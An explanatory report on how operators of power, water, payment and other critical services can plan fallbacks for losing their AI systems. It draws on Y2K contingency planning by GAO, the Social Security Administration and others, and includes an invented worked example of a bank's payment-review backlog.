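# Keeping Non-AI Fallbacks for Critical Infrastructure: Lessons from Y2K Contingency Planning

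## The Y2K problem and the idea of a fallback

A fallback is a way of delivering a service when its normal system is out of action. Staff may do the work by hand, run older software, or offer less of the service than usual. Power, water, health, transport and payment services have long needed fallbacks for their computers. As they come to rely on artificial intelligence (AI), they also need fallbacks in case the AI becomes unavailable.

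Much of what has been written about preparing fallbacks on a large scale dates from the late 1990s, when governments and companies got ready for the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. This was the risk that computers storing years as two digits would fail or miscalculate at the rollover from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000.

### The date fault

Early programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, so 1968 became 68. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reports in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that memory in the IBM 7094, a computer of the early 1960s, cost about a dollar per byte. Data went in on 80-column punched cards, and every extra digit used up a column. Programmers and their managers knew the shortcut would eventually break, but nobody expected software from the 1960s and 1970s to be running in 2000. Much of it still was, and newer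 programs that had to exchange data with it often kept the two-digit year to avoid the cost of converting dates.

The committee gives the example of calculating the interval from 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005, as a lender might when working out interest. The correct answer is 2005 − 1998 = 7 years. A program that stores only the last two digits of the year computes 05 − 98 = −93 years, or 93 if it drops the minus sign, and then uses the wrong figure in its next calculation. (The committee's report prints the negative answer as −7, apparently by mistake.)

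Comparisons between dates went wrong in the same way, some of them years before 2000. *Modernising Government in Action* (UK Government, 2000) describes a 1996 case in which a computer rejected a batch of tinned corned beef with a use-by year of 00 because it calculated that the tins were 96 years out of date. Any program that handled future dates, such as the expiry date of a credit card, could run into the problem well before 2000. A crash would be noticeable, but the Senate committee also warned of programs that would keep running and produce bad data, which users might discover only much later.

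The date 29 February 2000 could also cause failures. Century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400, as 2000 is, so a program with an incomplete leap-year rule would treat the date as an error. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, describes one such case. Louisiana's system for checking eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, did not recognise the date as valid and was interrupted for about ten hours.

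### From office computers to pumps and breakers

The fault also reached equipment that few people would think of as a computer. *A Primer on Embedded Systems* (Berger, 1998), written for the US electricity industry's research institute, described an embedded system as a device containing a computer dedicated to a single task, such as running a lawn sprinkler or part of an airliner's flight controls. Many of these devices contain a real-time clock, a circuit that keeps the date and time so the device can run timed sequences, track maintenance or stamp events in a log. Most clock chips stored the year in a single byte, as Turley (1997) explained in *Year 2000 Leaves Programmers Unruffled*, and software generally read that byte as the year's last two digits.

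Opinions differed on how serious the problem was in embedded systems. Turley, writing for chip designers, expected most of them to be unaffected because they did not use the year. A lift controller that calculated the wrong day of the week might run its weekday programme on a Saturday, which would do little harm. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem agreed that only a small number of devices in the power industry would have a fault, but it worried that nobody could tell which ones without testing every device. A single circuit board could carry 20 to 50 chips from various manufacturers, and two devices with the same name, model number and year might contain different chips.

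Inspection could also be misleading. Berger pointed out that a device whose clock stored four-digit years could still fail if the software that read the clock followed an older specification and dropped the century before passing the date on. Repair was not always simple either. According to Turley, the program in the cheapest controllers was held in permanent memory soldered to the board, so an engineer might have to replace the whole board.

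The optimists and the worriers disagreed less than they seemed to. Few devices would fail, but an operator who could not predict which ones would fail had reason to prepare for losing any of them.

Electricity was one of the services at risk. Embedded devices monitor and control generators, circuit breakers and switches, and central computers called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems supervise those devices. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999), a review of the industry by the audit agency GAO, reported that virtually all SCADA systems, and many of the devices they supervise, used embedded processors or systems with possible or known date problems.

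Computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves are now usually called operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the office machines that handle bills, payrolls and records. Berger noted that IT departments had traditionally not been responsible for embedded systems, and that by 1998 Y2K work on these systems was only just getting serious attention.

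### Repairing a system and planning for its failure

Y2K work came in two kinds. Remediation meant repairing or replacing the faulty system itself. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies, divided the job into five phases:

- awareness, in which managers learned of the problem and backed a programme to deal with it;
- assessment, in which staff listed their systems and ranked them by importance;
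- renovation, in which programmers converted, replaced or retired them;
- validation, in which they tested the results;
- implementation, in which the repaired systems went into service.

All five phases aim to make the normal system work, while a contingency plan is a written plan for continuing one service or process after its system fails. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), GAO's guide to such planning, included "the activation of manual or contract processes" among the steps. Two other terms from the guide recur in the Y2K record. The minimum acceptable level is the lowest output that the operator has decided it must sustain during a failure. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that puts the plan into effect.

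GAO doubted that every agency would finish its repairs on time, but its case for contingency planning did not depend on that doubt. The case also applied to agencies that expected to finish on time and might reasonably have questioned assigning scarce staff to planning.

One reason was that systems could pass their tests and still contain unforeseen faults, and repairs could create new ones. After the rollover, part of the nuclear material accounting software at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge site began writing file identifiers with four-digit years. The program that transferred the files was still written for two-digit years, so the transfer failed. Staff followed a contingency plan that they had updated and tested for Y2K, and moved the information on magnetic tape until the fault was corrected.

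Other failures would start outside the organisation. Federal agencies took in data from hundreds of state and local bodies and from private companies, whose repairs they did not control. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, had to return claims with impossible dates. GAO reported that by mid-February 2000 Medicare contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, most of them from providers that had not upgraded their systems.

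Agencies also could not work for long without shared services such as the power grid and the telephone network, which no agency could fix itself. Electric utilities, in turn, depended on telecommunications. Their control centres communicated with power stations and substations over telephone, microwave and satellite links, many of which belonged to telephone companies. The Senate committee called telecommunications the most important area in which electricity depended on another industry.

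So an organisation could repair all its own systems and still lose the service. The share of critical federal systems reported as ready rose from 21 percent in May 1997 to 99.9 percent in December 1999, but that figure covered only the government's own systems, not the suppliers and networks around them. The British government reached the same practical conclusion and asked every department to have initial continuity plans by January 1999 and full, tested plans by the end of that October, whatever the state of its repairs.

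The distinction applies fairly well to AI. Making a model more accurate or harder to attack is remediation, but it doesn't settle what staff will do when the model is unavailable.

### The bodies involved and the order of events

Five organisations appear often in the Y2K record. GAO audited the federal effort and wrote the guides that agencies worked from. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal spending and management, required the large departments to report their progress every quarter. OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), the eleventh report in its series, appeared on 14 December 1999, less than three weeks before the rollover.

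The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen, worked on the problem outside the federal government. It set up more than 25 working groups, each covering a sector of the economy, and these formed partnerships with over 250 organisations. The groups had to rely heavily on persuasion. The Department of Energy, which led the group on electricity, told the Senate committee that it had no authority to force the industry to comply.

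The department turned instead to the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), a voluntary non-profit body formed in 1968 in response to a cascading blackout that had left almost 30 million people without electricity. NERC set the operating and engineering standards for the continent's three interconnected grids, and at the department's request it surveyed how ready the utilities were. The Senate committee gave electric utilities priority over every other sector because little else works without power.

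Britain's counterpart was Action 2000, a private company that ministers created in September 1997. Ministers wanted small businesses to see it as independent of both the government and the computer trade. It began by raising awareness of the Y2K problem among those businesses, and its remit soon grew to cover the national infrastructure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1996 | A House subcommittee holds the first congressional hearing on Y2K |
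| February 1997 | GAO places Y2K on its list of high-risk areas for the federal government |
| May 1997 | OMB begins collecting quarterly progress reports |
| September 1997 | British ministers set up Action 2000 |
| February 1998 | President Clinton creates the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion |
| March 1998 | Action 2000 brings together Britain's main infrastructure providers in a National Infrastructure Forum |
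| April 1998 | The Senate establishes its special committee on Y2K |
| August 1998 | GAO issues the final version of its contingency planning guide |
| October 1998 | Congress gives companies limited legal protection for sharing Y2K information, and provides $3.35 billion in emergency funds |
| January 1999 | NERC reports that utilities were on average 44 percent through repair and testing the previous November |
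| 30 December 1999 | A federal coordination centre starts round-the-clock monitoring |
| 1 January 2000 | Rollover |
| 28 February 2000 | The centre resumes monitoring for the leap day |
| 29 February 2000 | The Senate committee issues its final report and disbands |

The rollover passed with mostly minor faults. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem gave its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the subtitle *Crisis Averted*. Many people outside computing instead called Y2K a non-event or a hoax. A later study of the US Air Force's preparations, published by the National Academies Press, found that surprisingly little analysis had followed the rollover.

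### What has to be in place

The Senate committee described critical infrastructure as the computerised and physical services essential to the minimum functioning of the economy and government. A presidential directive of May 1998 listed the American ones: information and communications, energy, banking and finance, transport, water supply, emergency services, public health, and the authorities that keep government running. Most of these were, and still are, privately owned.

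Reversion is the switch to the fallback when such a service loses its normal system. Its success depends on reversion capacity, which is the trained people, equipment, records and authority that make the switch possible at a given moment. Suppose a water company's contingency plan is a written procedure for working its valves by hand. The company has reversion capacity only if someone on the current shift has learned the procedure, the handwheels still turn, the paper map shows where the valves are, and the shift leader may give the order without waiting for a director's approval. The company can lose any of these without any change to the plan.

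Y2K planners avoided part of this difficulty because they knew the date. An organisation could hire, train and rehearse for a single weekend, then stand its people down after the leap day. OMB made a similar point when it commented on GAO's review in 2000, saying that a finite problem with a fixed deadline was much simpler to address than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. An organisation is unlikely to know in advance when it will lose an AI system. It could happen next week, or in ten years, after the people who remember the older way of working have left. The organisation therefore has to decide what to maintain, year after year, so that a service can run without its AI.

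## How infrastructure comes to depend on AI, and how the AI can be lost

An organisation has to know what its AI does before it can prepare to run without it. Some systems give advice, such as a forecast, a warning or a proposed action, and a person decides what to do with it. Others act directly, for example by sending a bid, declining a payment or steering a vehicle, and a person may look at the result only later, if at all. Work slows down when an advisory system is lost, but an action that the AI controlled directly stops until someone or something else takes over.

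Even a regulator may not know which AI systems its utilities use. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to describe, within 60 days, every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. They must also report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission defined AI broadly, as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That definition can cover older forecasting software as well as chatbots.

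### What AI does now

Most of the AI uses that New York's power companies describe are advisory. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI to spot equipment problems early and to help with inspections, mapping and customer service. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data when managing vegetation. In Texas, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the grid operator ERCOT, describes software that gives control-room staff recommendations in real time.

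California's grid operator, CAISO, which also oversees reliability across much of the western United States, receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, estimates that reviewing them takes about 40 analyst hours a day. A group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, now analyses more than 500 of the next day's requests each night in under eight minutes. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the decisions. Khuhro works for OATI, which built the system. The 40 hours and the eight minutes do not measure the same work, because the reviewers still have to read what the agents produce.

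Direct control is easier to find in electricity trading. The owner of a large battery in Australia's main electricity market submits bids to the market operator and revises them as conditions change. WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* explains that software called an autobidder can work out a strategy, submit the bids and act on the operator's dispatch instructions. Some autobidders use AI and others use conventional optimisation. AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third party services* (2026), a bulletin from the Australian energy regulator, told companies to maintain appropriate oversight. It highlighted arrangements in which bids go straight to the market operator and the company cannot check or adjust them.

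Other services also mix advice with control. Water companies use machine learning to find leaks and predict demand. Much of the AI in hospitals helps read medical images, and a doctor normally makes the diagnosis. In payments, a fraud model can score a card purchase while the customer waits, and the bank's software may decline it without human review. Road transport uses AI both to suggest routes and to drive taxis.

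The consequences of failure differ too. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, contrasts a bank whose model sends an unneeded fraud alert with an electric or water utility whose AI-enabled controls fail, cutting off power or water. This contrast slightly understates the risk at banks, since a fraud model that wrongly declined every purchase would stop people from buying food.

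### How an optional tool becomes necessary

When staff first adopt an AI tool, they can usually return to the old method the next day. Several changes can take that option away, and they don't have to happen in a fixed order.

Staff begin to follow the tool by default. At CAISO the agents finish their analysis before the reviewers start work, so they begin the day with the anomalies the agents flagged. Reviewers can overrule the agents, but they have less reason to work through every request from the beginning, and people lose skills they rarely use.

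Then the organisation cuts posts or leaves them empty. Forty analyst hours equal five people working eight-hour days. If a manager moved those five to other work, CAISO would still have its written procedures but not the staff to follow them every day. Khuhro does not report any such cut. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually across infrastructure, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course. Their forecast could come true without redundancies if employers simply stopped replacing people who retire.

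The volume of work may also grow beyond what people could handle, as with bidding for Australian batteries. Modo Energy (2025) counted about 5,000 energy bids a day across the market in 2021 and 30,000 in 2025, about one every three seconds. The *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) from AFMA, a financial industry body, says that batteries need many more revised bids than conventional power stations because they must track their charge and trade in several markets at once. If a new battery has had an autobidder since its first day, its owner has no manual practice to return to.

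But some of that volume may be unnecessary. Modo Energy found that bidding more often did not bring in a larger share of the available revenue. That share depended on accurate forecasts. A battery owner could perhaps fall back on fewer, simpler bids and accept a lower income, although Modo Energy also found that the best results required late revisions.

People who handle only the exceptions can still be overwhelmed when too many arise at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had enough staff for ordinary days, but now hundreds of cars needed help at the same time. The company said afterwards that a spike in these requests had caused delays, and some cars stood still in the road.

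Finally, engineers build other systems that need the AI's output. CAISO's new software shows its staff the spare capacity in each part of the western grid, which they could not see before. If they come to rely on this information for planning, they will have no older source for it to go back to. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described a design in which AI agents query grid data, run conventional power-flow software and pass results to one another. They warned that stale data could lead to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures.

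By then even a regulator may hesitate to remove the tool. PYMNTS reported that Australia's market rule-maker considered restricting autobidders but called the idea problematic because the software was essential for handling complex systems.

AI also depends on infrastructure. Pendleton and colleagues point out that it needs data centres, which need electricity, water and telecommunications. A long blackout could therefore disable the AI that a grid operator was counting on to help restore power. Y2K planners faced a similar problem because electric utilities and telephone companies depended on each other.

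### How the AI can be lost

The simplest way to lose the AI is through an outage at a supplier. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud computing region in Virginia disrupted many online services, including the AI search engine Perplexity and the apps of several British banks. An outage like this leaves an operator's pumps, breakers and local software working, but it may also disable the fallback if that runs in the same cloud. Customers can usually expect the service to return within hours or days, but many of them lose it at the same time. A utility that planned to borrow staff from a neighbour might find that the neighbour has lost its AI too. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarises a warning from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that a single attack on the companies and equipment behind AI could spread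 across several industries.

An AI system can also keep running after its output has stopped being reliable. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising false alerts. Doctors and nurses could still use patient records, laboratory tests and their own judgement. A failure like this causes no outage, so someone has to notice the problem and have the authority to act on it.

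Operators may find it hard to tell when an AI system has met a trigger for reverting to the fallback, and the trigger is of little use if they can't. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, an expert told Wilden (2026) that few utilities could retrace which data an AI system had used, what action it had taken and why. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their operational systems. Lee runs Dragos, a firm that sells such security, but the expert's account raises a similar concern.

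Suppliers also change and withdraw models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models, including GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT menu, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after complaints. Businesses that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface kept access throughout. If they had lost it, they would still have had their own software and data, but they would have had to test a replacement, whose answers might have differed in ways that mattered.

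Open-weight models offer some protection, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run a private copy. But their licence terms can still change. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, noted that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It added that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A copy that a company had already downloaded would keep running, but the company might never get a better one.

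A legal ban can apply even to a private copy, which would still work but be illegal to use. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data at the end of March 2023, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. How much time an operator gets depends on the ban's wording. The US government moved to restrict foreign-made drones in December 2025, but it targeted new models and components, which is easier on operators than an order to stop at once. By then, according to the House committees, companies running power grids, water systems and pipelines were using cheap drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI.

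The last kind of loss is isolation, in which the operator deliberately cuts operational technology off from outside networks and suppliers while the service continues, usually because of a cyberattack. Local controllers and any AI installed on site should keep running, but anything that depends on an outside connection, including AI, stops. Ireland's health service took a broader step in May 2021, when it shut down its computer systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet to contain ransomware.

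A control room that loses its outside connections may also lose some of its software, depending on where that software runs. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), from the US electricity industry's research institute, describes an assistant that answers questions about grid alarms. A utility can run it with an open-weight model on its own server or a laptop, without an internet connection, or in a private cloud with access to the strongest commercial models. OATI runs its control-room software entirely in its own data centres, so a customer that cut every outside link would lose it.

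Installing AI on site therefore protects against several of these losses, but it can increase exposure to a ban. The House committees found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance that buyers wanted. An American utility that wants a local model to survive an outage may choose a Chinese one, which the US government could later prohibit.

### Acting before AI is embedded

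Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators and governments need to act now, because once AI is built into infrastructure, fixing problems or reversing course will be difficult and prohibitively expensive. They point to utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues also see an opportunity in the current building boom, since companies already spending heavily on AI have the means and the incentive to pay for resilience.

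The stages of dependence suggest that fallbacks are often easier to provide early than late. Keeping five experienced reviewers costs their salaries, but rebuilding the team ten years later would also mean finding someone to train the new reviewers. EPRI's assistant for grid studies lets engineers switch between language models from several suppliers or run one on their own machines. Its developers could include that choice at the start more easily than a utility could add it to dozens of finished tools.

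In November 2026, the chairmen of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared Chinese open-weight models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small and rural carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, described the chairmen's message as a warning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

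The chairmen's foreword is less definite about how long removal takes. It says that removing foreign technology "takes years" once it is deeply embedded, and that the same pattern is emerging in AI. It also says that replacing products derived from AI models "can take months of work". Finding those products may be harder than replacing them, because a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it inside another product without disclosing where it came from. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. None of them runs a power grid or a water system, so the report offers little direct evidence of how long removal would take there. Even a few months would be a long time for a water company to manage without a fallback.

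There may still be time to act in the energy sector. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the International Energy Agency found energy companies were still struggling to adopt AI tools. This seems to conflict with the claim that AI is already becoming essential to running the grid, although both can be true if a few operators are far ahead of the rest.

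### The case that AI makes services more reliable

Most operators adopt AI to solve real problems, and refusing it could make a service less reliable. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says that AI can predict when equipment needs maintenance, monitor critical sites and help to balance electricity networks that are becoming more complex and decentralised. It also says that cyberattacks on energy utilities have tripled in four years, and calls AI a critical tool for defending against them. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report of November 2026, recommends that policy support AI defences for operational technology and make resilience a central aim.

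Supporters can also argue that older methods are no longer good enough. Grid operators now have to manage more solar and wind power and larger sudden demands from data centres, and according to Khuhro they often have less experience than their predecessors. If a model detects a failing transformer that an inspector would have missed, customers avoid a power cut.

These are good reasons to use AI, though the evidence for them is uneven. Reviewing outage requests faster is useful, for example, but it does not show that blackouts have become less frequent. A system that prevents many small failures may also expose a service to a rare large one, especially if many operators rely on the same supplier. An operator who accepts all the reasons for using AI may therefore still need a fallback. The better the AI works, the less often staff will use that fallback, and the more deliberately the operator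 will have to maintain it.

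## Choosing and planning a fallback

Before an operator can maintain a fallback, it must decide what the fallback will be and when to use it. GAO's August 1998 contingency planning guide set out a method for making both decisions, and OMB adopted it for federal agencies. Much of the method also suits AI, apart from its reliance on a known deadline.

### GAO's four phases

GAO divided the work into initiation, business impact analysis, contingency planning and testing. In the first phase, an agency set up a working group that reported to senior managers and included disaster recovery specialists, contract experts and people from the agency's main business units. The group listed the agency's core business processes and identified an executive responsible for each. A core process is something the agency has to get done, such as paying pensions, and it may depend on dozens of computer systems.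 The executive responsible for pensions has to think about how to pay them even if the computers stay down.

In the business impact analysis, the group worked out what would happen to each process if its systems failed. GAO told agencies to assume they had lost every critical system, and to consider also losing power, telephones and transport. The group then set a minimum acceptable level for each process and a recovery time objective, the target time for getting it working again.

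A minimum acceptable level can be ambiguous if it is expressed only as a share of normal output. A water company that supplies 30 percent of its usual volume might give every home a few hours of water a day, or give most homes none. PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), a report by the US president's science advisers, proposed targets that also limit how many people lose a service and for how long. In one example, no more than 50,000 people would be without water, power or another service for more than seven days.

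The third phase was to choose a fallback for each process. GAO told agencies to compare the options by how much of the process they could support, how long they would take to deploy, and what they would cost over their whole life, including training and maintenance. An agency could make a quick fix, replace part of the failed system, replace all of it, or pay a private company to do the work. If it replaced the system itself, it had three ways to do so:

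- An automated replacement was another complete system, such as a commercial package that already handled dates correctly.
- A semi-automated replacement provided only the basic functions, for example through a standard database or accounting program, and left the rest to staff.
- A manual replacement relied on people. GAO did not consider this desirable, because it normally meant hiring and training more staff.

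Agencies' plans were often modest. Route Fifty's *Unemployment payments are safe, Labor says* (1999) describes a plan in the US Virgin Islands for staff to write benefit cheques by hand. As a stopgap, three states entered a fixed end date for the benefit year in applicants' files, although they would have to correct individual records later.

The Department of Education had to plan for colleges that could not confirm which students were enrolled and therefore eligible for financial aid. According to GAO, the department would let these colleges use enrolment records from the previous autumn to credit students' accounts, but not to pay students or parents directly. Colleges would later return any aid credited to ineligible students. The department also said it would not enforce some of its usual requirements. An operator replacing AI with a simpler method may need similar permission from its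 regulator, and it is better to ask before the AI fails.

In the fourth phase, agencies tested whether staff could activate the fallback in time and whether it could support the process. GAO also told them to check that staff could record and track everything they handled using the fallback. Without those records, an agency might pay the same claims twice once its computers came back.

### Working back from the deadline

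Choosing a fallback did not settle when to start deploying it. For Y2K, an agency could calculate the latest safe date:

latest start = date the fallback must be ready − time needed to deploy it

GAO gave the example of a plan that took eight months to deploy. To have it ready by 31 December 1999, an agency had to set a trigger date of 30 April. An agency that expected to finish its repairs in March could wait to see whether they worked, but one that expected to finish in August had to start on the fallback in April, before it knew whether it would need one.

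*Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 46-98*, issued by Kilbane as head of the federal unemployment insurance service, required state agencies to submit contingency plans. The Department of Labor's *Business Continuity Planning Matrix*, attached to the letter, showed them how to set priorities and triggers. States scored each failure by multiplying its probability, from 0 to 1, by its impact, from 1 to 10. In the first sample row, local offices entered claims on old, untested computers. The impact was 8 and the score was 5.6, which implies a probability of 0.7. Staff had until 30 October 1998 to test and repair the computers. If the repairs were unfinished on 30 November, the state would activate its contingency plan.

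Another row is less convincing. It concerned wage records that the state could lose on 1 January 1999, a year before the rollover. Because the repairs were almost complete, the state prepared only a preliminary fallback. If the system was still not ready on 1 December, staff would develop the full version and put it into effect. The trigger date was therefore sound only if they could do both within 31 days.

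GAO also told agencies to set up a business resumption team for each core process. The team would run the fallback and deal with any problems that came up.

Agencies needed a Day One plan for the rollover, with a detailed schedule for the last days of 1999 and the first days of 2000. GAO's *Y2K Computing Challenge* (1999) advised them to decide who would be on duty, which systems to shut down, in what order to restart and test them, and at what level of failure to call in a resumption team.

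### The plan that other agencies copied

In 1999, the Social Security Administration (SSA) paid pensions and disability benefits to about 50 million people. It began work on Y2K in 1989 but still had no specific contingency plans when GAO reviewed its progress in October 1997. Its managers had doubted that they needed any. Kathleen Adams, a senior SSA official, recalled in Route Fifty's *SSA* that the agency's contingency plan had been to finish the work a year early.

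SSA issued a 32-page plan in March 1998 and updated it every quarter. GAO recommended it to other agencies as a starting point, and Adams encouraged them to copy it. The plan covered five core processes: issuing Social Security cards, recording earnings, paying claims, handling changes to existing benefits, and telling the public about new rules. For each process, SSA estimated how soon a failure would affect its work. It expected most problems to appear early, perhaps on Monday 3 January 2000, one of the agency's busiest days of the year. Others might not have any effect for a month, which could leave time to repair them.

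*Government Contingency Plans Readied As Year 2000 Deadline Nears* (Hankins, 1999) reports that SSA officials regarded a table as the core of their plan. The table listed each process, the systems it relied on, the risks to those systems, the event that would trigger the plan, the action to take and the people responsible. The format is easy to copy, but filling it in was probably more valuable. When SSA asked how staff would do their jobs without computers, it found that some no longer knew how to take a claim on paper.

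The plan also had to cover organisations that SSA did not control, because benefits reached people through the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, commercial banks and the post. If a bank failed to credit a payment, any of SSA's 1,300 field offices could issue an emergency draft that worked like a cheque. Route Fifty's *SSA will deliver even if banks aren't ready for 2000* (1999) notes that SSA already used a similar procedure when cheques went missing in the post.

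Drafts could help the customers of a few banks, but not the whole country. With 50 million recipients, each office would have had to serve more than 38,000 people if every payment had failed. For a wider failure, SSA said it would consider sending payments early if it knew by December that banks or the postal service were not ready.

Dyer (1999), SSA's deputy head, described to Congress a Day One plan scheduled almost hour by hour. On Thursday 30 December, SSA would shut down its computers early so that staff could collect the year's last transactions from nearly 1,400 offices. Just before midnight on Friday, the main data centre would switch to generators running on jet fuel. On Saturday, about 100 selected offices would process typical cases, and repair teams would have that night and Sunday to fix any faults before SSA opened on Monday. SSA also stopped optional software changes months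 beforehand to avoid introducing new errors.

GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2000) records only three minor Y2K faults, two involving email, and SSA served the public as usual. Its plan is therefore good evidence of how to prepare, but the rollover did not show whether its offices could have run on paper.

### Comparing fallbacks for AI

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, advises operators to ensure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. An operator can also switch to another AI supplier or reduce the service. These options differ in how quickly they can start, how much work they can handle, and whether they would survive the failure that removed the original AI.

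| Fallback | Speed | Independence from the original failure | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Minutes if trained staff are on shift, months if the operator has to hire them | High if staff have their own records and instruments | Low, and limited by the number of staff |
| Older rule-based software | Minutes if it is installed and has current data | High if it runs on site, but lower if it uses the same faulty data | Often near normal, with more errors |
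| Second AI supplier | Minutes if engineers have already connected and tested it, otherwise weeks or longer | Uncertain, since both suppliers may use the same cloud or fall under the same ban | Near normal, unless many other customers switch too |
| Reduced service | Often immediate | Usually high, because it needs fewer systems | Only the part of demand that the operator has chosen to meet |

A second AI supplier lets staff keep working in much the same way and gives good protection if the first supplier goes out of business or withdraws a model. It gives much less protection against a cloud outage that affects both suppliers, and none if the operator has to cut all its outside connections. GAO raised a similar concern about Y2K repair contractors, telling agencies to confirm that important vendors would be available and to avoid relying exclusively on a vendor that also served other clients.

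When there is too much work to do by hand, rule-based software is often a better first choice. Engineers can inspect its rules and predict what it will do, but someone has to keep the rules up to date. Software that balanced a power grid in 2015 may not suit one with far more solar panels, and fraud rules that nobody has changed for five years will miss newer kinds of fraud.

The contract with the AI supplier can also affect whether an operator is able to use its fallback. CISA advises operators to ask whether a product can work on their own premises without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. It also says the operator should control when AI features are switched on or off. Without that control, an operator might have a working older system and still be unable to use it.

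Operators can combine these fallbacks. A bank might use simple rules to approve small payments, have staff review urgent larger ones, and delay the rest.

### An invented example: reviewing payments

Suppose a bank uses AI to review payments that its fraud system has flagged. The AI clears all 10,000 payments flagged each day and could clear 12,000. The bank sets its minimum acceptable level at 30 percent of the flagged payments, or 3,000 a day. A trained reviewer can clear 40 a day.

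The bank therefore needs 3,000 ÷ 40 = 75 reviewers on duty every day. If each works five days a week, it needs 75 × 7 ÷ 5 = 105 reviewers in all, before allowing for holidays and illness.

These reviewers meet the minimum but leave 7,000 payments a day unhandled, so the backlog after 14 days is 7,000 × 14 = 98,000. When the AI returns, it can handle 12,000 payments a day, but 10,000 of those are new, which leaves room for only 2,000 from the backlog. Clearing the backlog therefore takes 98,000 ÷ 2,000 = 49 days, and the two-week outage disrupts the service for nine weeks in total.

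Each day without the AI adds three and a half days of catching up. If the AI could clear only 10,000 payments a day, it would never catch up without help. Spare capacity in the normal system is therefore part of the contingency plan, even though nobody uses it during the outage.

The bank could shorten the recovery in two fairly simple ways. It could keep the 75 reviewers working after the AI returns. The reviewers and the AI would together clear 5,000 old payments a day and finish in about 20 days. Or the bank could use older software during the outage to approve low-risk payments automatically, though it would have to accept some extra fraud. If the software approved 4,000 payments a day, the backlog would reach only 42,000, and the AI could clear it alone in 21 days.

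The plan should also specify which payments reviewers handle first, because a delayed salary or house purchase can do more harm than a delayed online order.

Government advice reported by Cybersecurity Dive tells infrastructure operators to be ready to work in isolation for weeks to months, so two weeks is not a particularly long outage to plan for. After 60 days, the bank's backlog would be 420,000 payments, and the AI would take 210 days to clear it. A minimum of 30 percent might be tolerable for two weeks but is unlikely to be tolerable for two months.

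### When people are too slow

Some processes happen too fast for a person to take over. Equipment that protects a power line has to detect a short circuit and open a breaker in a fraction of a second, while an operator might need several seconds just to read the alarm. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can get worse before operators notice it.

The fallback then has to be automatic too. It could be a simple controller that follows fixed rules, such as one that keeps a battery's output constant. In other cases, the operator can slow the process enough for people to manage it, for example by running a treatment plant at a lower, steady rate.

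If neither is possible, the remaining option is a safe shutdown. Many industrial sites have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, controls and valves that stops a process when a reading passes a fixed limit. This system should not depend on the AI whose failure it must handle. CISA says large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology.

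A shutdown protects people and equipment, but it stops all output, so it cannot meet a minimum acceptable level for long. It can, however, give staff time to act. If a waterworks stops safely and its tanks hold 12 hours' supply, the crew has 12 hours to restart it by hand before homes lose water.

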